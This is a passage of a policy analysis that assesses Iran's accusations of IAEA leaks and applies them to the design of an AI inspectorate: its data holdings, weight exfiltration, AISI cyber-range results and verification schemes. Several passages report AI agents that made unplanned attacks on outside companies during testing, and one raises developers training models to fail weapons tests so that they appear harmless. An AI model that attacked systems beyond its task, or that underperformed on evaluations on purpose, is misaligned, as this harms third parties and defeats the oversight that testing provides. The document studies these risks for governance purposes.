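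The account of the bodyguards' phones depends on anonymous Iranian and Israeli officials. If Israel had a source in Vienna, a story about careless bodyguards would help its officials hide it. Iranian officials had reason to blame the IAEA instead, which would have embarrassed them less. Yet according to Ynet's *The weak link*, the newspaper's account reflects the findings of an Iranian intelligence inquiry, and Israeli sources confirmed most of it.

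Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi made a similar admission in July 2026 about the strike that killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February. He said that Israel's precise knowledge of the timing of several high-level meetings that morning pointed to a serious breach, which Iran had probably not yet closed, according to ABP Live's *Iran FM Says Intelligence Breach Behind Ali Khamenei Assassination May Still Exist*. The remark was not about the scientists, so it can't settle how Israel found them. But Iran doesn't declare its leader's meeting schedule to nuclear inspectors, and if Israel had a source that good inside the state, it had less need of one at the IAEA.

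### Did the IAEA supply the scientists' names?

Each of Iran's claims can now get one of three verdicts. "Shown" means the evidence would be hard to explain without a leak. "Possible" means a leak could have happened and some evidence points to one, but other explanations fit at least as well. "Unsupported" means the published evidence gives no reason to think a leak is more likely.

The IAEA had some of the names. It had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh about a military research centre he once ran, and Iran refused, according to *Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*, a profile on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. In December 2011 the Associated Press reported that Iran had identified Hashemitabar to the agency as part of the nuclear programme but would not let inspectors question him. In April 2012 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung cited intelligence sources who named Seddighi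 Saber as one of two scientists whose identities the agency knew.

These three cases weaken the claim that inspectors met scientists and then passed on their names, because Iran kept at least two of the men away from inspectors. All 11 men killed in June 2025 had worked for or with SPND, the defence ministry organisation that succeeded the Amad Plan, while inspectors dealt mostly with the civilian side of the programme.

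The agency's 2011 report, which prompted the protest about naming scientists, identified only one man as involved, according to Kreider and Momtaz. He was evidently Fakhrizadeh, whom the UN Security Council had already sanctioned in 2007. The Council sanctioned Abbasi-Davani in the same round, and attackers tried to kill him three years later. Abbasi-Davani's entry in the UN Security Council's (2025) list includes his birthplace, his employer and a note that he worked closely with Fakhrizadeh.

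A defender of Iran's claim could object that these lists are not fully separate from the IAEA. Governments that draft sanctions read the agency's reports, so some names may have passed from an inspector's notes into a public list. But information also flowed the other way, since member states gave the agency intelligence about Iran's weapons work. In the German report, intelligence sources told a newspaper which names the inspectors had.

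The Associated Press story is the best evidence for Iran's claim. Its headline attributed the news to diplomats, so a name that Iran had given the agency in confidence apparently reached the press through people who dealt with the agency. But Hashemitabar died more than 13 years later, and by 2025 nobody needed a leak from Vienna to learn who he was, because the US government had published his name and job.

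It is therefore possible that the IAEA supplied names. The stronger claim, that the June 2025 killings depended on those names, is unsupported. Israel had other sources for the names, and it also needed current locations, which the agency was very unlikely to have.

The most useful new evidence would be a victim whom Israel could have identified only from inspection data. The Institute lists eight more people whom Iranian media counted among the dead scientists, but it found little public information about them. They would be the obvious cases to check, but not all of them were targets. One was Hashemitabar's wife, and an artificial intelligence specialist may have died because a building opposite his home blew up. The verdict would change if one of the others turned out to be a deliberate target who appeared only in inspection records, or if Israeli files contained a list of names copied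 from a document produced in Vienna.

### Did only the IAEA know about the fuel plant?

Mohammad Eslami's claim that only the IAEA knew the location of the fuel plate plant fails because Iran built and ran the plant, so its managers, staff and suppliers also knew where it was.

Even if he meant that nobody outside Iran except the IAEA knew the exact building, Israel had agents inside the country, and its planners had been compiling lists of nuclear sites for at least seven months before the war.

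He also said that inspectors had been due to visit one of the bombed sites on the morning of the attack, according to Iran International. Agency staff who knew about the raid would be unlikely to have planned a visit for that morning. This counts against coordination between the agency and Israel, though it does not rule out a leak months earlier.

The claim is unsupported and, taken literally, wrong. Eslami could make it testable by identifying the building and the date Iran first told inspectors about it. An investigator could then check whether the building was visible on earlier satellite images and whether Israel had listed it as a target before that date.

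A mistake in the declaration would be even stronger evidence. Suppose Iran's declaration accidentally gave an old building number, and the first bomb fell on the old building. Spies and satellites would have led the attackers to the right place, so the error would suggest that they used the declaration. It would not show whether they copied the declaration in Vienna or in Tehran.

### Do the published letters prove collusion?

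Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, claimed the first of the captured Israeli files showed that Rafael Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025).

The main evidence was the Israeli ambassador's request for a meeting with Grossi. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates the request to 10 May 2016, more than three years before Grossi took over the agency. A request for a meeting does not show that the ambassador received anything.

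The emails about a university panel have even less to do with inspections. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports that in one, the ambassador complained that an academic would discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she, as an official, had to ignore it.

None of this material, as described, contains anything that inspectors learned in Iran. The letters identify no information that the agency could have passed on, so they do not prove collusion. Iran's secrets could still have reached Israel through Vienna.

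In September 2025, Iran's intelligence ministry broadcast private photographs of Grossi, including some of his family at Disneyland, and said they came from Israeli intelligence. According to Iran International's *Iran says it obtained secret files on Israel's nuclear program* (2025), the ministry presented them as proof that Israel spies "on everyone", including the IAEA chief. AFP could not verify the broadcast's claims. If the photographs did come from Israel, they suggest that it was spying on Grossi. They don't rule out that he was helping Israel, because intelligence services also watch people who work for them. But a service that could get his family photographs might also have been able to get his work files, so Iran's secrets could have reached Israel without anyone at the agency agreeing to it.

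Iran could strengthen its case by publishing one of the confidential letters that its officials say they found in the Israeli files. Investigators would first have to check that the letter was confidential, because the agency publishes some of Iran's correspondence. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/1301* (2025), for example, is a letter that Iran sent Grossi on the day Israel attacked, and an Israeli copy of it would prove nothing. A letter that the agency had never circulated would be evidence of the stronger kind in the worked example. It would be stronger still if the Israeli copy carried a stamp or note added after the letter reached Vienna, because a copy made by a spy in Tehran would lack one. Investigators would still have to work out whether someone at the agency handed it over, a diplomat passed it on or a hacker took it.

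### Why the agency cannot clear itself

The IAEA could refute the argument about the 2016 letter, but it could not prove that it never leaked information. To do so, it would have to account for every copy of every file, and every conversation its staff have had about those files, over more than 20 years. Access logs can record who opened a document, but not what that person later told others. The agency also has no power to search the embassies of the governments that receive its reports.

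The IAEA cannot open its files to prove its innocence, because they contain other states' secrets. Showing Iran what inspectors had recorded about its scientists would also give Iran the sort of documents that the agency accuses Iran of stealing. The attacker could settle the matter by revealing its sources, but no intelligence service will do that to clear an inspectorate, and few Iranians would believe Israel if it tried.

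Fair Observer's opinion article *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) proposes that Iran ask the IAEA's Board of Governors for an independent investigation of Grossi and his team. Such an inquiry could usefully examine logs and interview staff. But the Board's members, including the United States, receive the reports that may have leaked, so the inquiry would have to investigate the Board that commissioned it, and it could not compel a government to answer.

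A finding of "no evidence" from such an inquiry would also do little to rule out a leak. In the same set of 100 invented cases, if the inquiry missed seven leaks out of ten, it would find nothing in 7 of the 10 cases with a leak and in all 90 without one. The chance that the body leaked would fall only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

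## What an AI inspectorate would hold, and who would want it

Most plans for an AI inspectorate start with computing chips, as nuclear inspection starts with uranium. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are relatively easy to count. But a count alone would verify very little, and every further check would bring inspectors closer to the secrets of AI companies and governments.

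### The file on an AI developer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This would produce a site-by-site register of a country's AI computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes that developers will be able to spread the training of one model over many sites. If so, the register would have to include small data centres, some of which foreign governments may not know about.

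Counting chips does not show what they are doing, since the same hardware can train a banned model or answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre log its chips' work, so that inspectors could check that the unexplained hours were too few for a banned training run. Inspectors could test the log by re-running some of the jobs, but they would then need access to the developer's most valuable secrets, including the code and data behind each job and usually a saved copy of the partly trained model.

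The openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the logs of a data centre that served them would record some of that work.

An agreement might also require tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects outside testers to need controlled access to the model and perhaps its weights, the numbers learned in training. He also proposes that developers announce large training runs in advance, forecast the model's capabilities, and describe how they protect it from theft. National regulators would come first, and an international agency would later monitor their work.

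Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and staff interviews are likely to work well and could support claims about models, working practices and chip production. An inspectorate that used them would hold the names of researchers it wanted to question and of those who had talked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also gives its inspectorate a division that would receive sensitive information from every party. The draft acknowledges that the division must convince intelligence services that it will not expose their methods. A thief who got into its files might learn how governments spy on one another, as well as what the inspectors had found.

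### Theft, alteration and accusation

The table sets out what could go wrong with each kind of lab data. The last column assumes that nobody can prove the accusation.

| Lab data | If someone steals it | If someone alters it | If someone alleges a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre registers | Attackers get a list of sites to bomb, sabotage or hack | Missing chips can train a model unseen | States stop declaring smaller sites |
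| Computing logs | Rivals learn what a developer is training and when it may finish | A banned training run passes as ordinary work | Developers hand over vaguer logs |
| Training code and methods | Rivals copy the method | Inspectors check code that the developer never ran | Developers stop letting inspectors read code |
| Model weights | The thief can run the model | Inspectors test a different model from the one in use | Developers refuse to submit models for testing |
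| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Thieves learn which model is worth stealing, and for what | A dangerous model looks safe, or a safe one dangerous | Developers dispute every bad result |
| Security arrangements | Thieves get a guide to breaking into the laboratory | Weak points vanish from the record | Developers describe their defences in generalities |
| Names of researchers and whistleblowers | Dismissal, prison or worse for the people named | Suspicion falls on the wrong person | Witnesses stop coming forward |

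Alteration may be worse than theft for a body whose job is to certify facts, though it gets less attention. Scher and Thiergart discuss a proposal for a chip that reports its own location and proves its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and the inspectorate would certify that the chip was still on site after it had been moved. Model tests have a similar weakness, because inspectors need proof that the model they are testing is the one the developer uses.

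As with Iran's accusations, suspicion of the inspectorate would depend largely on who else held the information. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks it may be very feasible to keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, each a multi-billion-dollar investment, but much harder to track the top hundred. If a missile hit one of the ten, few people would believe the attacker had needed an inspector's help to find it. A strike on a small site that the state had declared only to the inspectorate would look much more suspicious.

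Training methods are the hardest case. Suppose a company starts using a technique that its competitor had shown to inspectors. Its engineers could have invented the technique, pieced it together from published research or hired someone who knew it. Although the competitor could never prove a leak, the inspectorate, like the IAEA, could never disprove one. A body that read training code at several companies should expect to be accused of leaking eventually, however well it behaved.

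### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Someone who steals the IAEA's file on an enrichment plant still needs a plant, the material and several years to enrich uranium. An AI inspectorate's files could contain the dangerous thing itself, a copy of a model's weights. A thief with enough suitable chips could run the copy immediately, without the rules and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

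Theft of this kind also can't be detected by the accounting that nuclear safeguards depend on, because copying a file leaves the original in place. There may be less time to react, too. Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, while an important change in an AI system could conceivably take hours, minutes or seconds. He adds that this isn't self-evident, and that the most dangerous activities may take months.

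Nuclear and chemical inspectors see information that nobody can take back, such as a plant's process diagrams. But a government that steals a centrifuge design or a nerve agent recipe still has to build a plant and buy materials, and both leave traces. A rival AI company that learns a better training method already has the chips and engineers to try it the same week.

Model weights are much larger than written descriptions of training methods, which matters a great deal for protecting them. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Copying a page that describes a training method, at about 3,000 bytes, takes about 24 millionths of a second.

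| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 terabyte of weights | One page of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 0.024 milliseconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.4 milliseconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 24 milliseconds |

A slow connection therefore helps protect weights. If the machines that hold them can send out only 10 megabits a second, a thief needs more than nine days of continuous copying, during which an alarm on unusual traffic has a good chance of going off. The thief can halve that time by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality. Carrying the file out by hand avoids the network altogether, and Brundage's inspectors would check that nobody was sneaking weights out on thumb drives. Whoever guards the weights has to control the room and the machine's ports as well as the network connection.

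These measures don't protect a training method that fits on a page. Any usable connection is fast enough to send it, an alarm set to detect terabytes will miss it, and an inspector can memorize it. Its secrecy depends on how many people read it and whether anyone recorded it in the inspectorate's files. The same is true of a whistleblower's name.

### Who would come for it

Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat, and frame their report around how the United States and China could check each other. A rival state would want the weights and methods for its own developers. It might want the description of a laboratory's security even more, since that would help it steal from the laboratory directly and repeatedly.

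Such a state might get access through its own nationals on the inspectorate's staff, without having to break in. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that the verifier could be a technical body staffed by representatives of some of the countries that sign. The paper acknowledges that the choice of verifier affects the security risk, but balances this against each country's need to be confident that the others are complying. Keeping a rival's nationals away from sensitive files gives the rival less reason to believe the body's findings, but some of those nationals may report to an intelligence service if they are given access.

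Rival companies would mostly want training methods and advance notice of competitors' plans. Belfield expects international oversight to concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. He suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports on how data centres use their chips, but with so few companies, an unusually large data centre identifies its owner even without a name. Recruitment is another problem, because most people who can read training code learned to do so at the companies under inspection, and many will want to go back. A five-year secrecy rule for former staff, like the OPCW's, would probably outlast the commercial value of most AI methods, but it would be hard to enforce against someone whose next employer merely benefits from what they know.

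The inspected party would want to see the test questions in advance. A developer that had them could train its model to fail the ones about weapons and so appear harmless, much as Iran is accused of preparing its answers from stolen IAEA reports. Harack and colleagues therefore list secret test content among their best practices, while keeping the equipment that runs the tests open to examination. A government whose company was under inspection would also want to know which employees had spoken to the inspectors. If the findings went against it, it might publish stolen files to discredit the inspectors, as the GRU did with the anti-doping records.

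An intrusion may not have a human planner. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on other companies during testing.

### What an attack costs now

In 2018 the GRU sent four officers abroad to break into the OPCW's network. The best public evidence on how much of a hacker's work AI can now do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds imitation company networks and tells a model to take them over.

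In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Because the network had no active defenders, AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, so it set out to build harder tests.

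One of these, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it is a fair stand-in for a body that stores lab data. It separates the research network from the office network, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its computers. Unlike earlier tests, it was built without a deliberate way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

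| Test | Model | Successful runs | Typical time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended network, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| Same network, May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

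The May figure comes from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical cost of a successful attack fell by about 60 per cent from one OpenAI model to its successor.

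These figures cover computing only, and the test was easier than a real attack. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, roughly the position the GRU team was trying to reach from the car park in The Hague, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave them a better start than AISI intended. Nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. It still regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

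A second tester, Irregular, reached a more cautious result on one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent on tasks that Irregular classes as evasion, almost the same as its predecessor. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy, with no one on guard, was less than fully hardened. A body with round-the-clock monitoring and up-to-date software may still keep these models out, but one that relies on good design and automatic protection probably can't count on doing so.

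Lower costs also bring in more attackers. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months. He expects models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's to be available to anyone during 2027. A company or criminal group that could never have mounted the GRU's operation could then attempt something similar, and no developer could switch the model off. Defenders can use the same models to look for their own weaknesses, but they have to fix all the serious ones.

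The short lag also helps the inspectorate. If free models catch up within half a year or so, stolen weights lose much of their value in about that time, at least for hacking. Most lab data would need protection for months or a few years, but a whistleblower's name would need it for as long as the people they exposed hold power.

### Who holds lab data today

Government institutes, private testers and the European Commission already hold some of what an AI inspectorate would hold. AISI gets some models before their release, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its access to versions with the safeguards disabled is worth stealing. Someone who obtained an AISI tester's login could use the model for attacks until somebody noticed and cancelled the login. Theft of the weights would be more serious because nobody can cancel a copy. Private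 testers such as Irregular may also hold valuable records of the attacks that worked.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is the closest thing to an inspectorate with legal powers over many companies. It gained those powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered model safety and security, including how developers guard their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. A separate set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

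A thief planning to break into a laboratory would first want a document like the company's honest answers to the security questions. A company that sends false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The office may also run its own tests, and the Commission is building secure facilities for this and discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 22 October, less than eight weeks after the first requests went out, the Commission detected an attack on its own systems. A spokesman said the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool but declined to say who they were, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, which automates the search for weaknesses in computer systems. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says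 hackers used AI tool* (2026) notes that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The attack disrupted payroll, leave and medical claims for more than ten days. The Commission later found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people registered with its online training site, EU Academy (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). It was at least the Commission's third security incident of the year. A breach in January involved its mobile device systems, and in March someone stole almost 92 gigabytes of data from the cloud service behind its public website, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues*.

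None of these accounts reports that AI Office files were stolen, and TechCentral.ie says the personnel systems are separate from the Commission's main document servers. But personnel systems hold home addresses, phone numbers and salaries, and investigators were still trying to find out whether the attackers had taken any of this data. Anyone with those details could write a convincing email to the officials who handle the companies' answers, much as the GRU tried to do with OPCW staff in 2018.

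## Deciding what an AI inspectorate collects and where the data stay

The European Commission asked AI companies how they protect their models so that it could evaluate their answers, and it now has to protect those answers from theft. An AI inspectorate would have to do the same for almost everything it collected. Collecting more data would give it more ways to detect cheating, but would also make each theft more damaging to the companies and governments it inspects.

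Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, consider this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Its severity depends partly on how sensitive the information is. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq for fear that foreign powers would learn about his security apparatus and use the knowledge against his regime. His fear had some basis, since American intelligence was using the inspectorate as cover. The severity also depends on how much inspectors learn beyond what they need. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather trade secrets from ordinary biotechnology companies. Finally, it depends on what other governments already know, since an inspection gives nothing away if their spies and satellites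 have already seen everything it would accidentally reveal.

An inspectorate's designers can limit how much inspectors learn beyond what they were sent to find out, though they can't make a training method less sensitive or a rival's spies less capable.

### Where to set the threshold

An inspectorate can't lose data it never collected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty built around the United States and China, would have each country register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need a week to perform the 10²² operations at which a training run requires approval, and two years to perform the 10²⁴ at which the draft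 bans it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, uses a much higher threshold and covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

The low threshold catches more cheating but makes theft of the register more damaging. According to the draft treaty's commentary, intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, while sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A stolen register would therefore tell a major power little about the biggest sites, but it would reveal the smallest ones, which that power might not otherwise find.

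Leaving out smaller sites also has a drawback, because Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread its training over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A new body with untested security could start with a threshold of a few thousand chips and lower it once it has shown that it can keep its list of sites secret.

States can also bargain over when the inspectorate sees the data. A log of a training run is much less useful to a competitor six months after the run, but an inspectorate that waited that long to see it would learn of a banned run six months late.

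### Keeping copies

An AI inspectorate could store the information it collects at its headquarters, as the IAEA does with most of its own. Inspectors could then recheck old information. In 2022 the IAEA could tell that Iran's uranium figures did not add up because it still had the figure Iran had given for experiments declared in 2003. An AI inspectorate that stored models could run a test invented in 2029 on a model from 2027. It could also check whether the model a developer later presents as the 2027 one is the same model.

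Storing every party's data in one place is better for re-analysis than any of the alternatives, but a single break-in would also expose more data, because the thief would get all of it.

The technical body in the draft treaty could ask for copies of partly trained and finished models. The treaty reduces the risk of storing them by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the stored models would be modest by the standards of 2025. If an agreement allowed the largest training runs, the same clause would put the world's most valuable models in one place.

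### Looking without taking

Inspectors can also examine data on site and take away only their findings. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code for any training run above 10²² operations used only permitted methods, and they would have to approve the run in writing before it began. They could review the code and training data at the developer's facility, which would log their access, but they could not remove data or storage devices.

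Inspections like these could start now. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and there are precedents. Microsoft and Huawei let governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but they could not enter the plants.

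A thief who broke into the inspectorate would then get little except findings and notes. The inspectors would still remember what they had read, and Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. They suggest banning former assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. Their most extreme version would keep assessors in isolated quarters for years, an option they consider unworkable in most cases. They also doubt that assessors looking through a huge dataset would notice much that their software had missed.

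An inspectorate that leaves logs with the developer and keeps only its own notes gives up the chance to recheck the original logs. If someone suspects a year later that a log was false, the inspectorate has only a note saying that the log looked fine, and the developer may have changed the log since.

### Fingerprints instead of files

A cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint for data, solves part of that problem. The developer runs a file through a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. It gives the string to the inspectorate and keeps the file. If inspectors later ask for the file, they run the same formula on it, and a matching string shows that it is the same file. Changing a single letter would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the contents from the string.

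A thief who stole the fingerprint of a short fact, such as a chip count, could run the formula on every number up to a million and see which one matched. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the fact before computing the fingerprint and keeping that number secret until inspectors ask to see the original.

Fingerprints let an inspectorate check a government's register of sites without holding the full register. Suppose a government has 200 small data centres and hands over a fingerprint of each entry in its register. The inspectorate picks entries at random, the government reveals them, and inspectors visit those sites. If 10 of the 200 entries are false, checking 20 gives a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 40 gives a 90 per cent chance. After 40 checks, someone who stole the inspectorate's files would get 40 addresses instead of 200.

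This catches false entries but not sites that the government left off the list. Harack and colleagues explain that proving something exists is much easier than proving that nothing else does. To look for missing sites, an inspectorate would need other evidence, such as a count of chips as they leave the factory.

A fingerprint is also useless if the developer deletes the original, so an agreement would have to require developers to keep their files and treat a missing one as a violation. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the file was accurate. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that hardware make the fingerprints automatically, either in the AI chips or in network equipment that both sides have inspected and that records everything passing between machines. The basic technology is mature, but they say that many questions remain about how difficult it would be to install the network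 version at scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

### A data centre that neither side controls

Inspectors have to test a model itself to find out whether it is dangerous, and neither the United States nor China is likely to send its models to the other's computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, without either being able to see the other's data. The developer would send an encrypted copy of the model there. The computers would confirm that it matched the fingerprint made earlier, run the inspectors' secret tests, and report the result to both sides. They could then erase the copy.

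A thief who got in at the right moment could still take whatever was on the machines, including model weights. The parties are the most likely thieves, because their own people would guard the building. Keeping the computers off the internet would help, but each side also needs to receive signals from the site to know that the other has not tampered with it. Harack and colleagues leave open how to do both.

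The inspectorate could not retest an old model in a mutually trusted computing facility unless the developer had kept the model and agreed to send it again. The bigger problem is that nobody has built such a facility. Harack and colleagues list a roadmap for one as research still to be done, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Releasing only a yes or no

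Hardware can also limit what a check reveals. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already offer "confidential computing", which runs an agreed program on private data and shows the participants only the result. Inspectors can then test a developer's model without seeing it or revealing their test questions to the developer.

It isn't clear that this would hold up against a government. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. Their warning came two years before AI models solved the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. Harack and colleagues add that someone with physical access to the hardware might extract data or change how the system behaves, so inspectors would also have to monitor the machines.

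Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, but at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers reveal at most 125 bytes, about two lines of text. Copying a one-terabyte model this way would take 8 trillion answers, but identifying a person takes far fewer. The draft treaty's commentary puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000, and 13 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one of them, because 13 answers can distinguish 8,192 people. A test with access to personnel records could therefore be designed to identify a particular researcher while appearing to check something else.

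Letting the developer read the test beforehand would expose any trick in it, but the questions have to stay secret. Harack and colleagues therefore call for research into ways to show that a hidden test does only what it is supposed to do, though they accept that such methods may never be perfect.

Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem in theory, because they let one party prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But they require so much computing that Harack and colleagues call them impractical at scale, and it is unclear whether they could answer most of the questions an AI agreement would raise.

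Some checks need almost no data. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. That link can carry text answers to customers' questions but is too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the hardware but would never see any code. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check, and the inspectorate would have no record of what the chips had done if it later had doubts.

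### When the parties inspect each other

Governments could also do without a central body, as they usually have in arms control. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses a database at Uppsala University to classify 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms agreements by who does the checking. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty checked compliance in 26 per cent, and an outside body did so in 21 per cent.

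Institutions ran about a fifth of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Chennery and colleagues conclude that credible institutions matter most when relations are hostile. They recommend that governments begin with bilateral arrangements to oversee AI laboratories while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the counts reflect what negotiators agreed to, which may not be what worked.

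Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, used the same database to score how strict each agreement's verification was, from 0 to 100. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). They attribute this to symmetry, since each side had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same power to insist on them. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which the IAEA did the inspecting, came fourth (48.82), so a central body can also carry out intrusive inspections. The ranking depends partly on weights that Wan and colleagues chose. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events to be more realistic than deep access to systems and training data.

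If two countries inspect each other, there is no central file to steal. But inspectors who read training code would take a rival's methods home, whereas inspectors at the gate of an American or Soviet missile plant saw little that their own side's designers could use. Other countries would have to rely on the two governments' accounts of what they found.

### Counting the holders

The risk of a leak depends on how many organisations hold copies of a file as well as on how secure each one is. Suppose that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file in a given year, and that a leak by one doesn't change the chance of a leak by another. With 35 holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30 per cent. With 5 holders, it is about 5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance rises to 97 per cent with 35 holders and about 40 per cent with 5.

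An inspectorate that shared its files with a body the size of the IAEA's 35-member Board would have to assume that they would leak.

Independence is a strong assumption. If many holders used the same faulty software, their leaks would tend to happen in the same years. This clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak for a given level of individual risk, though a shared flaw would probably also raise each holder's risk above 1 per cent. One careless holder can add more risk than many careful ones. If one of the five has a 20 per cent chance of leaking and the other four have 1 per cent each, the chance of at least one leak is 23 per cent, about the same as with 26 careful holders.

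The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that the data need protecting from one of the holders. With the United States and China as the only holders, the calculated risk of a leak would be just 2 per cent. But if a treaty entitles both to every file, the Chinese government will certainly receive an American developer's data without any leak.

### Three published designs

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, meant to be independent so that a cheat who defeats one still faces the others.

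| Layer | How it would check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Chip makers may not be trustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
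| Sensors | Meters record measurements such as power use, and a secure cluster re-runs some of the declared work to see whether the totals add up | Unsolved technical problems |
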